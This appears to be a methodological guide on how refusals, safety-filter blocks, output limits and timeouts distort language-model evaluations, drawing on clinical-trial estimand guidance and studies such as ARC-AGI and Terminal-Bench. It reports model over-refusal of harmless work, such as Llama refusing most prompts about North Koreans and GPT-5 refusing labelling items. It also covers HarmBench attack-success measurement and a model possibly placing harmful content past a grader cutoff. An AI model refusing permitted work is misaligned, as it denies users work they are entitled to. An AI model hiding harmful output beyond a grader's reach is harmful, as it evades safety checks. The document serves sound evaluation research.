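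E9(R1) recommends that researchers define the quantity they want to estimate (the estimand) before they design the trial. The definition has to cover "intercurrent events", which occur after the start of treatment and change what a measurement means or prevent it from existing. If researchers choose the estimand only after seeing the results, they can report whichever of 42% and 60% they prefer.

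ICH distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data. Researchers can still take the final measurement from a patient who stops taking the drug, but not from one who has left the study. A refusal is closer to a patient stopping the drug, because it also happens in ordinary use, while a dropped connection is missing data. The guideline warns that poor records can confuse the two, since "loss to follow-up" may describe a patient who gave up on a drug that wasn't working. The equivalent in a language model study is a refusal that the harness logged as an empty response.

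E9(R1) describes five strategies for intercurrent events. The table translates them to refusals and filter blocks.

| Strategy | In a clinical trial | For refusals and filter blocks | Accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's measurement whether or not the event happened | Score whatever the system finally returns | Depends on what follows the refusal |
| Composite | Make the event part of the outcome, so that stopping the drug because of side effects is a treatment failure | Count a refusal as a wrong answer | 42% |
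| Hypothetical | Estimate the measurement as if the event had not happened | Estimate what the model would have answered without the refusal or block | Between 42% and 72% |
| While on treatment | Use measurements up to the event | Score the work done before the refusal or block | Depends on the partial work |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not have the event | Study only questions that the model would answer | 60%, if those are the 700 it answered |

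ICH says researchers generally can't use the treatment policy strategy when patients die, because no later measurement exists. The same is true when a model refuses a single question and nothing follows. The strategy works if a fallback then answers, or if an agent declines one step but continues the task.

A study that uses the composite strategy has to state how it counts refusals. In an accuracy test, a refusal counts as a wrong answer and lowers the model's score, while in a test for harmful instructions it usually counts as a harmless response and improves the score.

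The hypothetical strategy needs a precise scenario. "If the model had not refused" could mean that the developer had switched off a classifier or that it had never trained the model to refuse, and the model might answer differently in each case. ICH warns similarly about "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient didn't need it. Researchers can sometimes observe how a model answers with the classifier off. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes an access system for vetted users who work on science or dual-use technology, and says the company's support team can explain the exemptions. A developer can also test its own model without the filter.

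The "while on treatment" strategy suits an agent that works through a list of tasks and refuses partway. But if the tasks get harder, an agent that refuses after ten of them will have a higher success rate than an equally good agent that refuses after 40. ICH therefore wants the timing of the event reported alongside the result. Hernán and colleagues argue that this strategy describes how to handle the data and doesn't define a quantity to estimate.

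The principal stratum strategy matters most when comparing models. Suppose the model in the example, A, is compared with a model B that answers all 1,000 questions and gets 500 right. A leads 60% to 50% when only answered questions count. But suppose B got 420 right of the 700 questions A answered, and only 80 of the 300 A refused. Both models then score 60% on the questions they both answered, and A leads only because it refused the harder ones. ICH warns against the same error in trials, where the patients who stop taking one drug often differ from those who stop taking the other.

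Hernán and colleagues object that nobody can identify the patients in a principal stratum, because nobody can know how a patient would have responded to the treatment they didn't receive. This is less of a problem with language models, since a researcher can send every question to both models. But a model may refuse a question on one repetition and answer it on the next, so the researcher needs several repetitions and a rule for classifying questions that a model only sometimes refuses. The result also covers only the questions that both models answer, and adding a third model can change that set.

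They also criticise E9(R1) for starting with a list of events, and would define the question first, because the question determines which events are a problem. Death from another cause complicates a trial that measures heart disease, but not a trial that measures "heart disease or death". This criticism seems right for refusals too. A refusal is an ordinary result in a study of a deployed system, and becomes a problem only when the study measures capability. The guideline is still useful because it allows a different strategy for each kind of event. A study of the model's own behaviour could count model refusals as results and apply the hypothetical strategy to filter blocks, provided the log keeps them apart.

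### Which requests models refuse

Most studies that have examined the pattern of refusals find that it depends on the subject of the request, the people it mentions and the model. The answered-only rate may therefore be a biased estimate of what models can do.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small models prompts about people who differed in nationality and mental health. One set asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting the person a room. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Another set asked what action to take, for example on housing assistance, and Llama refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused no prompts in either set. The gap appears in only one model, which has eight billion parameters, but it is large and appears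 in both sets.

Audits of bias in language models often drop refusals before scoring, which removes this gap from the data. Kashif and colleagues tested whether restoring the refusals would reveal it. They ran all 154 refusals through seven tools that score text for bias: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models acting as graders. None identified the gap, because each tool scores one response at a time and a polite refusal looks unbiased. One word list had scored the responses about North Koreans 2.16 times as high as those about Americans on the first set. Including the refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, so the group that Llama refused more often looked better treated than before.

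The other word list did show a larger gap once the refusals were restored, but only because its software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" happens to be on the list.

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate, a harmless task with offensive input. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the dataset. For almost every model, the refused posts were more toxic on average than the dataset they came from. Posts about nationality appeared among the refusals at 1.63 times their share of the data, posts about religion at 1.49 times, and posts about gender and sex at 0.81 times. The refusal rates include responses that rewrote the post but added moral advice, so outright refusals were rarer.

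The same study covered five other languages. Most had lower refusal rates than English, and posts about political ideology were refused most often in French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. Each language had its own dataset, so the comparison with English does not separate the effect of the language from that of the posts.

#### Labelling text

Refusals can distort research that uses a model to label text, even when the research isn't about refusals. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and the model refuses to label half of the hateful posts and 5% of the rest. It labels 860 posts, of which 100 are hateful. Even if every label is correct, a study that leaves out the refused posts will report that 11.6% of posts are hateful instead of 20%.

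In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a test of hate speech detection in posts that combine text and images, GPT-5 refused 261 items, or 22.16%. Most of the other models refused almost nothing, so the study's standard scores exclude refused items. This makes little difference for a model that refuses two items, but GPT-5's standard score would cover only about 78% of the test. According to the study, GPT-5 often refused posts that were hateful.

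*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had models edit social media posts and removed every refusal "to avoid biasing our results". Removing them is partly reasonable, since a refusal message isn't an edited post. But the models refused because some posts were offensive, so the remaining results describe only the posts the models edited, which are probably milder.

Using models to guess people's demographic group from their names raises the same problem. Standard accuracy figures for this task leave refusals out of the denominator, and *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) predicts that refusals will be more common for ambiguous names and for some groups. If so, the accuracy figures overrepresent names that are easier to label.

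Some recent studies lost few or no labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) obtained valid labels for all 25,974 TikTok comments in a pool for detecting anti-immigrant speech. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) had models label 3,000 comments for hate speech, and Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 returned a valid label for every comment. A third model, Qwen3-32B, failed on 26, of which 15 came from Reddit, 11 from Twitter and none from YouTube. That is under 1% of the data and unlikely to matter much, though the failures were uneven across the three platforms, which the study compares. A researcher can't predict from the subject alone whether refusals will be a problem, and should run a few hundred items through each model before choosing one.

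#### Opinion surveys

Researchers often give language models questionnaires written for people, and the models often decline to pick an option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that used the Political Compass Test, which asks people how far they agree with 62 statements and offers no neutral option. Ten of the 12 studies instructed the model to choose an option.

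They then ran the test on ten models without that instruction. Four gave no valid answers, and another gave only one. Even the two most compliant models, both versions of Mistral 7B, gave invalid answers to about a quarter of the statements. When the prompt told the models to choose, one Mistral model gave a valid answer every time, while the two GPT-4 models still gave few or none.

Few of the invalid answers were refusals. In a sample of 100, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, but 63 gave arguments on both sides, 22 argued for one side and only six declined to answer. Counting all 100 as refusals would misdescribe most of them, and dropping the invalid answers would leave only the statements on which the model took a side.

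Forcing the choice gets an answer to every statement, which makes models easier to compare. But it only measures which option a model picks when it has to, and Röttger and colleagues argue that this can't show what a model's values are if it would normally not take a side. They also asked two of the models to write a short piece on each statement and take a clear stance. On about a third of the statements, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in writing. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently, but the distinction between a forced answer and a free one still applies.

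### Partial refusals

Some replies are neither a full answer nor a full refusal. A model may answer a safer question than the one in the prompt, give general information and leave out the part that matters, or add a disclaimer before answering fully. How to count these also depends on what the study measures. A study of the deployed system can score the reply as it stands, and an answer to a different question from the one the user asked is wrong. In a study of capability, a reply to a safer question belongs with the refusals, because neither shows whether the model could have answered the original question. A complete answer that follows a disclaimer can be scored like any other answer.

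A study of how the model behaves when it engages should give partial refusals their own category, because counting them as either answers or refusals can change a comparison. In the first set of prompts in Kashif and colleagues, 28 of 160 responses about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI before answering, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Americans got more hedged answers and North Koreans got more refusals, so a single rate combining the two would hide part of the difference.

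Partial refusals are hard to grade consistently. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to sort replies into refusals, partial refusals and compliance, and compared the results with human labels. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 98.4% for refusals but only 55.9% for partial refusals and 53.5% for compliance. People also disagree. The two annotators in the Political Compass study differed on 18 of 100 replies, and in ten of those only one of them called the reply a refusal. The final count was six refusals, so it depended mostly on how a refusal was defined. The researcher should settle the written rule, including examples of borderline replies, before grading starts.

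### Harmless requests that filters block

A filter block on a harmless request counts against the deployed system but shows nothing about the model. Developers acknowledge that such blocks happen but publish little about how often. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger four of its five named block categories, including cybersecurity and biology.

Its page on Sonnet 4.5, an older model, gives more detail about the causes. That model's filters target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but encoded strings, git commit hashes (identifiers for versions of code) and long, complicated system prompts can also trigger them. Coding tests contain a lot of such material, so a weapons filter could remove some of their samples. Those losses would depend on the prompts' format and differ between models with different filters.

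Researchers can estimate how often a filter blocks harmless prompts by sending it harmless prompts that resemble those in the study. If it blocks none of 300, the true rate is probably below 1%, because the upper 95% limit is about three divided by the number of prompts. A rate that low is a small problem for single questions but can be a large one for agents, which may call the model dozens of times in one task. If blocks are independent, a task with 50 calls has a 39% chance of at least one block at a rate of 1% per call, and about a 5% chance at 0.1%. Blocks probably cluster in certain tasks, so fewer tasks are affected, but those tasks are harder to finish.

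### Refusals in capability tests

By default, Inspect scores blocked samples the same way as any others. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that a blocked sample will typically score zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". The log still records the stop reason, but anyone who reads only the score will think the model couldn't do the task.

The option `fail_on_refusal` separates the two, but used alone it ends the whole evaluation at the first block, so researchers also need to tell Inspect to continue after errors. The setting can also apply to the grader, and researchers may want to switch it off there. By default, one of Inspect's two built-in agents tries again up to three times after a block and the other doesn't, so the same model can score differently in each.

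Some benchmarks change the test instead of the scoring. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, removed two tasks over refusals.

A system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, often includes capability scores. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know whether the classifiers were on, whether the tested version was the one on sale, and whether refusals scored zero. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge doesn't show that the model lacks that knowledge if most of the zeros were refusals.

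### Whether a refusal should score zero

Scoring refusals as zero matches what users receive, gives every model in a comparison the same denominator, and requires no assumption about answers that nobody saw. It also stops a model from gaining by refusing hard questions. If model A in the example also refused 100 of the questions it got wrong, its accuracy on answered questions would rise from 60% to 70%, but its accuracy over all 1,000 questions would stay at 42%. *JMed48k* marks refusals wrong for this reason.

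In tests of dangerous capabilities, a low score is reassuring, so scoring refusals as zero can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose 1,000 questions test knowledge of chemical weapons, and the developer treats any score above 50% as dangerous. If refusals count as wrong answers, the model scores 42% and passes. But it could score as high as 72% if it knew the answers to the 300 questions it refused. That matters if a filter fails, someone steals the model, or the next version refuses less. A safety case that relies on refusals should include tests of the refusals themselves, separate from the tests of knowledge.

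Scoring refusals as zero also hides the cause of a low score. A model that refuses 300 of 1,000 questions and gets 280 wrong scores 42%, the same as a model that answers all 1,000 and gets 580 wrong, although only the second is clearly less able. If the developer then adjusts its classifier, the first model's score changes although the model hasn't. In a test of harm or bias, the equivalent rule marks a refusal as clean, which produces the misleading improvement seen with the North Korean prompts. An opinion survey has no natural zero, since "no answer" isn't a point on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

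Scoring a refusal as zero is a sound default for measuring how well a deployed system serves its users. In a capability test, the resulting score is only a lower limit on the model's ability, and the researcher should label it as one and report the number of refusals next to it.

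## Setting token and time limits

Every request has an output limit, and many studies also limit the time, memory or money a task can use. A limit that is too low removes the longest answers. Models tend to write longer answers to harder prompts, so the remaining answers come disproportionately from easier prompts.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 questions are easy, and a model answers them in under 1,000 tokens each with 90% accuracy. The other 400 are hard and take 1,000 to 4,000 tokens each, and the model gets 40% of them right. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, it gets 540 + 160 = 700 right, or 70%. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, it finishes only the easy questions, and its accuracy changes from 70% to 90% if unfinished answers are excluded, or to 54% if they count as wrong.

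### Unfinished answers as censored data

When a limit cuts off a response at 4,096 tokens, the researcher learns that the full response would have been longer, but not how much longer or whether it would have been correct. Statisticians call such a length right-censored. In a medical study, the survival times of patients who are still alive when the study ends are right-censored too, because the researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long.

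Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, apply the idea to language models. At a limit of B tokens, each response has finished with a right answer, finished with a wrong one, or not finished. Write R(B) and W(B) for the shares of all responses that have finished right and wrong by then. Accuracy among the finished responses is

A(B) = R(B) / (R(B) + W(B))

Raising the limit lets more responses finish, which changes R(B) and W(B), so A(B) can rise or fall without any change in the model. Jiang and colleagues show three responses by Qwen3-8B to the same number theory question. One reached the right answer after 1,478 tokens, and another reached a wrong answer after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing prime numbers when the 4,096-token limit cut it off.

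Suppose that of 1,000 responses, 500 are right, 200 are wrong and 300 don't finish. The rate of right answers within the limit is 50%, which is a complete result if the goal is to measure what the model can do in that many tokens. The answered-only rate is 71% (500 of 700). The rate with no limit is between 50% and 80%, depending on how many of the 300 unfinished responses would have been right.

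The same run also gives the result at every lower limit, because the researcher can count how many responses had finished within it. The run can't show what would happen at a higher limit. Statistical methods for censored data don't solve this if every response had the same limit, because no response was observed beyond it. Jiang and colleagues restrict their predictions to the range they observed.

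### The o3 tests of April 2025

ARC-AGI is a set of reasoning puzzles that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models. In April 2025, the foundation tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models with low, medium and high effort settings. At high effort, most tasks got no answer because the models failed to respond or the calls timed out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the partial results, and a later post gives new scores at high effort. The table covers the 100 tasks in the first version, ARC-AGI-1.

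| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks returned at high effort | 37 | 29 |
| Accuracy on the returned tasks | 82% | 89% |
| Accuracy on all 100 if the missing answers are wrong | about 30% | about 26% |
| Accuracy on all 100 if the missing answers are right | about 93% | about 97% |
| Accuracy at medium effort | 53% | 42% |
| Later score at high effort | 60.8% | 58.7% |

o3 scores 29 points higher at high effort than at medium effort if the missing tasks are dropped, but 23 points lower if they are counted as wrong. The data therefore don't establish which setting is better, and ARC Prize left the high-effort runs off its leaderboard.

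ARC Prize also looked for evidence about the tasks that never returned an answer. Earlier answers were more accurate than later ones, and wrong answers tended to use more tokens, which suggests that accuracy on the missing tasks, the slowest of all, would have been lower still. More directly, models at lower effort were less likely to solve the missing tasks than the others. Results from other settings are good evidence about missing answers because they cover the same tasks, and most studies that run several models or settings already have them.

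ARC Prize concluded that the partial scores were at best an upper bound and expected them to fall. Its *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, published around June 2025, has the later scores, which on ARC-AGI-1 are 21 and 30 points below the answered-only rates. The post doesn't give the coverage of the new runs, so they are a rough check on the old ones.

The results on the harder ARC-AGI-2 were less consistent. In April, o3 returned 15 of 120 tasks with 6% accuracy, and o4-mini returned 11 with 18% accuracy. Their later scores were 6.5% for o3 and 6.1% for o4-mini. The 18% came from two correct tasks, so it could easily have been wrong by a factor of three even if the tasks had gone missing at random.

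ARC Prize was stricter with the high-effort run than with the medium-effort run, in which o3 returned answers for 93 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong and published a score of 53%. Treating the two runs differently makes sense, because the missing tasks could change the score by at most seven points at medium effort but by up to 63 at high effort.

Nobody at ARC Prize had set a limit meant to stop these tasks. According to the later post, the harness used only synchronous calls, in which the program keeps a connection open until the whole answer is ready, and these calls kept timing out at higher effort. OpenAI had since introduced a background mode for long requests. Researchers therefore need to find out what limits the client library, the network and the provider impose, as well as setting their own in the harness.

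### Token limits

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of the output limit by running Qwen3-8B on the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at seven limits, with the same prompts and scoring rule.

| Output limit (tokens) | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 1.36% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
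| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With a 256-token limit, only 40.8% of responses finished, but 51.55% scored as right. So at least a tenth of all responses were cut off but still scored as right, presumably because the model had already given the number and was still writing. Dropping every truncated response would discard these answers. *GlyphBench* (2026), a set of tasks for training language models, keeps truncated responses in the denominator and counts one as right if it contains an extractable answer. This rule is sensible for questions with a short final answer, as long as the extraction program doesn't pick up a number from the middle of the working.

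The same limit can affect two models differently. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4 scored 78.92% using an average of 379 tokens, while its reasoning version, Phi-4-reasoning, scored 72.23% using an average of 6,066. When the study limited output to 1,024 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning fell to 53.48%. Models without a reasoning stage stayed fairly stable under tight limits, so the gap between the two versions grew from about seven points to about 25. Both gaps are valid, but only the smaller one compares what the two models can do when they have room to finish.

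Training can also change how often a model reaches the limit. *GlyphBench* tested a model on a separate set of reasoning problems before and after training it on the benchmark's tasks. At a limit of 32K tokens, the truncation rate fell from 22.55% to 6.54%, and accuracy rose. Some of the accuracy gain may come from more answers finishing, so researchers who want to know whether the model reasons better should compare the two versions at a limit that both rarely reach.

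A limit can also create patterns in the results that look like facts about the model. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gave GPT-5 binary addition problems of increasing size. Depending on the input format, the limit cut off 3% to 25% of the responses, most often at intermediate sizes, and the study counted them as wrong. As a result, accuracy doesn't fall steadily with size in three of the four formats. Excluding the truncated responses would raise accuracy at some intermediate sizes by up to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main conclusion would stand, because GPT-5's grade wouldn't change on any task, but the shape of the curve would change considerably.

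### Time and memory limits for agents

An agent can keep working until something stops it, so agent tests usually limit the whole task as well as each response. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* lists Inspect's options, including clock time, working time, tokens, turns (calls to the model) and cost. When a sample reaches one of these limits, Inspect stops it without an error and scores whatever the agent has done, nearly always as incorrect. As with blocked samples, the score alone doesn't show why the sample failed.

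What a token limit counts can matter as much as its size. By default, Inspect's token limit counts both input and output, and an agent usually resends the whole conversation with each call. If the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens a turn, the agent reaches a 500,000-token limit after about 21 turns, when the model has written at most 42,000 tokens. Inspect can also count only output, which is better if the limit is meant to restrict how much the model writes.

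The number of tokens a model can write within a clock limit also depends on how busy the service is. In ten minutes, a model can write 30,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, but only 15,000 at 25 tokens per second. The same limit can therefore allow different numbers of tokens for two models, or for one model on different days. Inspect's working limit reduces this problem by leaving out time spent waiting, such as for a retry after a rate limit. But it can undercount working time, so UK AISI advises setting a clock limit as well.

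#### Which crashes change the score

Memory limits also cause losses, which Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark, on its own computing cluster. Its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and infrastructure errors stopped as many as 6% of tasks. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own memory and processor time, and the benchmark recommends an amount for each task. Anthropic's cluster killed any container that exceeded that amount, even for a moment, while the official leaderboard's system let containers exceed it temporarily.

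Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from the recommended amount (1x) to no maximum at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The post gives error rates for three of them:

| Maximum resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

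Between 1x and 3x, 3.7% of tasks stopped crashing and the score hardly changed. According to Anthropic, most of the agents that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway because they weren't on the way to a solution. If so, counting those crashes as failures did little harm. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, though. Almost four of the six points came after 3x, so the score rose about two points before it, which would also have happened if half of the tasks that stopped crashing had succeeded. The claim therefore depends on Anthropic's examination of the individual runs, which the post mentions but doesn't present.

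Beyond 3x, the infrastructure error rate fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost four. Even if the agent had solved every task that stopped crashing, that would explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from tasks that hadn't crashed at 3x. With more memory, the agent could install large software packages and run heavy tests, which allowed solutions that the limit had ruled out. At that point, extra resources were making the test easier as well as more reliable.

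A strict limit also favours some models over others. On one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models first install the standard Python data science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library and can succeed.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which tests agents on real software bugs. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. The effect went in the same direction on several Claude models, but Anthropic didn't rigorously test other companies' models. It recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than three points unless the configurations are documented and match.

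Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method of running the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then choosing a setting that doesn't affect the score. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. According to Terminal-Bench, the remaining errors are mostly model refusals and responses that exceed the output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still had some trouble with both time and output limits. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows 128K output tokens, which may explain some of Sonnet 5's failures.

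The maintainers also removed eight tasks and fixed 19. Of the eight, two were so easy that all the latest models solved them every time, two drew refusals, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The version number changed because the maintainers require every model to run again after any change to the agent's resources or the set of tasks. That rule makes sense because the limits are part of the test, so scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 aren't comparable.

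### Earlier problems with output limits

Researchers have run into these problems several times, and the outcomes are useful because some of the first explanations turned out to be wrong.

#### Attack success in HarmBench

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares methods for getting models to do harmful things, mainly by their attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that produce the harmful behaviour. Earlier studies often calculated this rate by searching responses for certain phrases, typically standard refusal wording. With that method, changing the number of tokens the model generated could change the rate by up to 30%. One likely reason is that a short limit can end the response before the model gets to its refusal, and the search then counts the response as a successful attack. Earlier studies had used different limits, so Mazeika and colleagues called comparisons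 between them "effectively meaningless".

HarmBench fixes the number of generated tokens at 512, which is high enough for its attack success rate to settle, and uses trained classifiers instead of a phrase search to judge responses. Its formula for the attack success rate includes the number of tokens, so the limit is explicitly part of the measure.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) found that studies still had no consistent standard for token limits. Some fixed the amount of text that the grader reads, and others fixed the amount that the model writes. The paper argues for grading the whole response up to the point where the model stops, because that is closest to what a real user would receive. That seems the better default, since a model can put the harmful part of a long answer after a cutoff such as 512 tokens.

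#### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for 15. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to write out every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to almost zero as the number of disks increased, and the researchers interpreted this as a fundamental limitation in how the models reason.

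Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models were running out of room. Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. A model can't write out the solution for 13 or more disks within the limit, and a failure there shows nothing about its reasoning. (If it writes the list once while reasoning and again in its answer, even 12 disks don't fit.)

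But the collapse came at about eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen's first version assumed that models rewrite the growing list at every step, which would have made them reach the token limit at six or seven disks and explained the collapse. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen accepted that the collapse comes well before the limit and argued instead that models choose to stop early. One model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A response like that ends normally, so its stop code doesn't show that it is incomplete.

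Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. Writing the program shows that a model knows the algorithm, whereas Shojaee and colleagues tested whether it could carry out the steps. The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that Lawsen called the comment a joke filled with errors.

The corrected arithmetic still holds, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper. They also removed the larger versions of a river-crossing puzzle after Lawsen pointed out that these have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general condition for solving the puzzle, under which a three-person boat can carry at most five pairs across.

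The main defence of the Tower of Hanoi result was that the first wrong move comes early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, when the model hasn't yet run out of tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later restricted its test to eight disks or fewer, with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and judged that tokens weren't the main constraint. The output limit therefore invalidated the results for the largest puzzles but doesn't explain the collapse. Checking where the first error occurs is useful in any task where a program can verify each step.

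#### A full stop that ended the answer

DROP is a reading test whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic. When Hugging Face added it to its public leaderboard of open models, most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on everything else. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* traced much of the problem to the use of a full stop as the stop string. If the answer was 12.25, the harness ended the response at 12, and none of the models examined got a decimal answer right.

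The same stop string also penalised some better models. After a correct answer, they went on to write another passage in the format of the examples in the prompt, and the harness didn't stop them until the first full stop in that text. The extra words lowered their scores. (The scoring code also failed to recognise some correct numbers that were followed by a line break.)

Hugging Face tried cutting the stored responses at the first line break instead, and the new scores matched the models' other results much better. But this couldn't restore decimals that the harness had cut off, because the models never wrote the missing digits. Hugging Face estimated that more than half of the examples would need new responses, and it removed DROP from the leaderboard.

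### Batch jobs that expire

Providers often charge less for requests submitted as a batch. The service processes them when it has capacity, within a fixed window that is commonly 24 hours. Any request it hasn't completed by then expires, usually with no partial text. An expired request is a timeout, but the log should label it separately from the harness's own timeouts because the cause is different.

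Expiry depends mostly on how busy the service is, so the lost responses may be close to a random subset of the batch. But a request still running at the end of the window is more likely to have a long response. If the study repeats each prompt several times, the researcher can check for this by comparing the lengths of completed responses between prompts that had an expired request and prompts that had none.

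If each model or condition has its own batch and one batch runs late, that model or condition loses far more samples than the others. Researchers can avoid this imbalance between conditions by randomly mixing prompts and conditions across batches. Different models often need separate batches, so it helps to submit these at about the same time and to record a batch identifier with each attempt.

The harness's own limits may need to change too. Inspect's time limit measures clock time, so a 15-minute limit that works well for ordinary calls could stop every sample in a batch that takes several hours.

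### Choosing a limit

The best way to choose a limit is to run a pilot with generous limits and see where the results stop changing.

1. **Choose the pilot prompts.** A few hundred is usually enough, but they need to cover every topic and condition, including the hardest prompts, which reach a limit first. Every model in the study should answer them.
2. **Run them with the highest output limit the provider allows.** Providers charge for the tokens a model writes, so a high limit costs more only when a response uses it. The time limit should be long enough that a slow response reaches the token limit first. At 20 tokens per second, for example, 32,000 tokens take about 27 minutes, so an hour leaves a reasonable margin.
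3. **Calculate the results at lower limits.** Cutting the stored responses at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens gives the cut-off share and the score at each limit without further calls. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) did this with 45,000 responses from three models and a limit of 65,536. Halving the limit would have cut two right answers from one model, five from another and none from the third. This doesn't work if the model is told its limit or adjusts its reasoning to a budget, in which case each limit needs its own run.
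4. **Choose the lowest limit at which both the cut-off share and the score have stopped moving.** The tolerance should be fixed in advance, for example a change of less than one point when the limit doubles. It should apply to each model and condition separately.

The share of responses cut off also limits how much a higher token limit can change the score, apart from random variation, because the other responses aren't affected. In Verma's test, a limit of 512 tokens cut off 3% of responses, so the score could change by at most 3 points, and doubling the limit raised it by 1.14. At 1,024 tokens, only 0.2% were cut off, so there was little reason to go higher. When measuring a rare behaviour, though, cutting off even 0.2% of responses can be too much.

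A fixed tolerance is better than a statistical test for comparing scores at two resource settings. Anthropic advises setting resources so that the scores at the lower and upper settings are "within noise" of each other, but a small pilot is so noisy that almost any two settings will pass this test.

The share of cut-off responses sometimes stops falling before it reaches zero, even as the token limit rises. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) doubled its limit from 32K to 64K tokens and found similar truncation rates, because most responses that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second. Reading the ends of these responses usually shows why. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, only 31 responses reached the limit, and 25 of them ended in an exact repeating loop. A repeating response is unlikely to finish at any limit, so an accuracy test can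 reasonably count it as wrong.

If the score is still changing at the highest limit the researcher can afford, the limit has to be part of the measure, as in "accuracy within 16,000 output tokens". A comparison with another study is then fair only if that study used the same limit. Reporting the score at two or three limits is better, since it shows whether the score rises or falls as the limit increases. A fixed limit can also be the right choice from the start, for example if a company will only pay for 2,000 tokens per answer. Unfinished answers then count as failures.

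The truncation rate in the full run may differ from the pilot's, so the researcher should check it again afterwards for each model and condition. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) multiplies the truncation rate by the difference in pass rate between truncated and complete responses, and flags any combination of model and category where the product is 0.04 or more. The product is the change in the score from dropping the truncated responses, as given by the bias identity.

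The product can be smaller than the effect of truncation because the grader saw only the text before the cut, so the study is wrong to call it an upper bound. Suppose 10% of responses are truncated and half of them pass, the same as for complete responses. The product is zero because the pass rates don't differ. But if all the truncated responses that passed would have failed once complete, the overall pass rate is five percentage points too high. The truncation rate is the safer figure to check.

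## Retrying failed calls without favouring some answers

When a call fails or returns nothing usable, most harnesses send the request again. The retry produces a new response, which may differ from the one that was lost. The new response is a fair replacement if the failure had nothing to do with what the model was going to write. If some answers fail more often than others, retrying makes the answers that fail less often overrepresented in the results.

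### Retrying refusals

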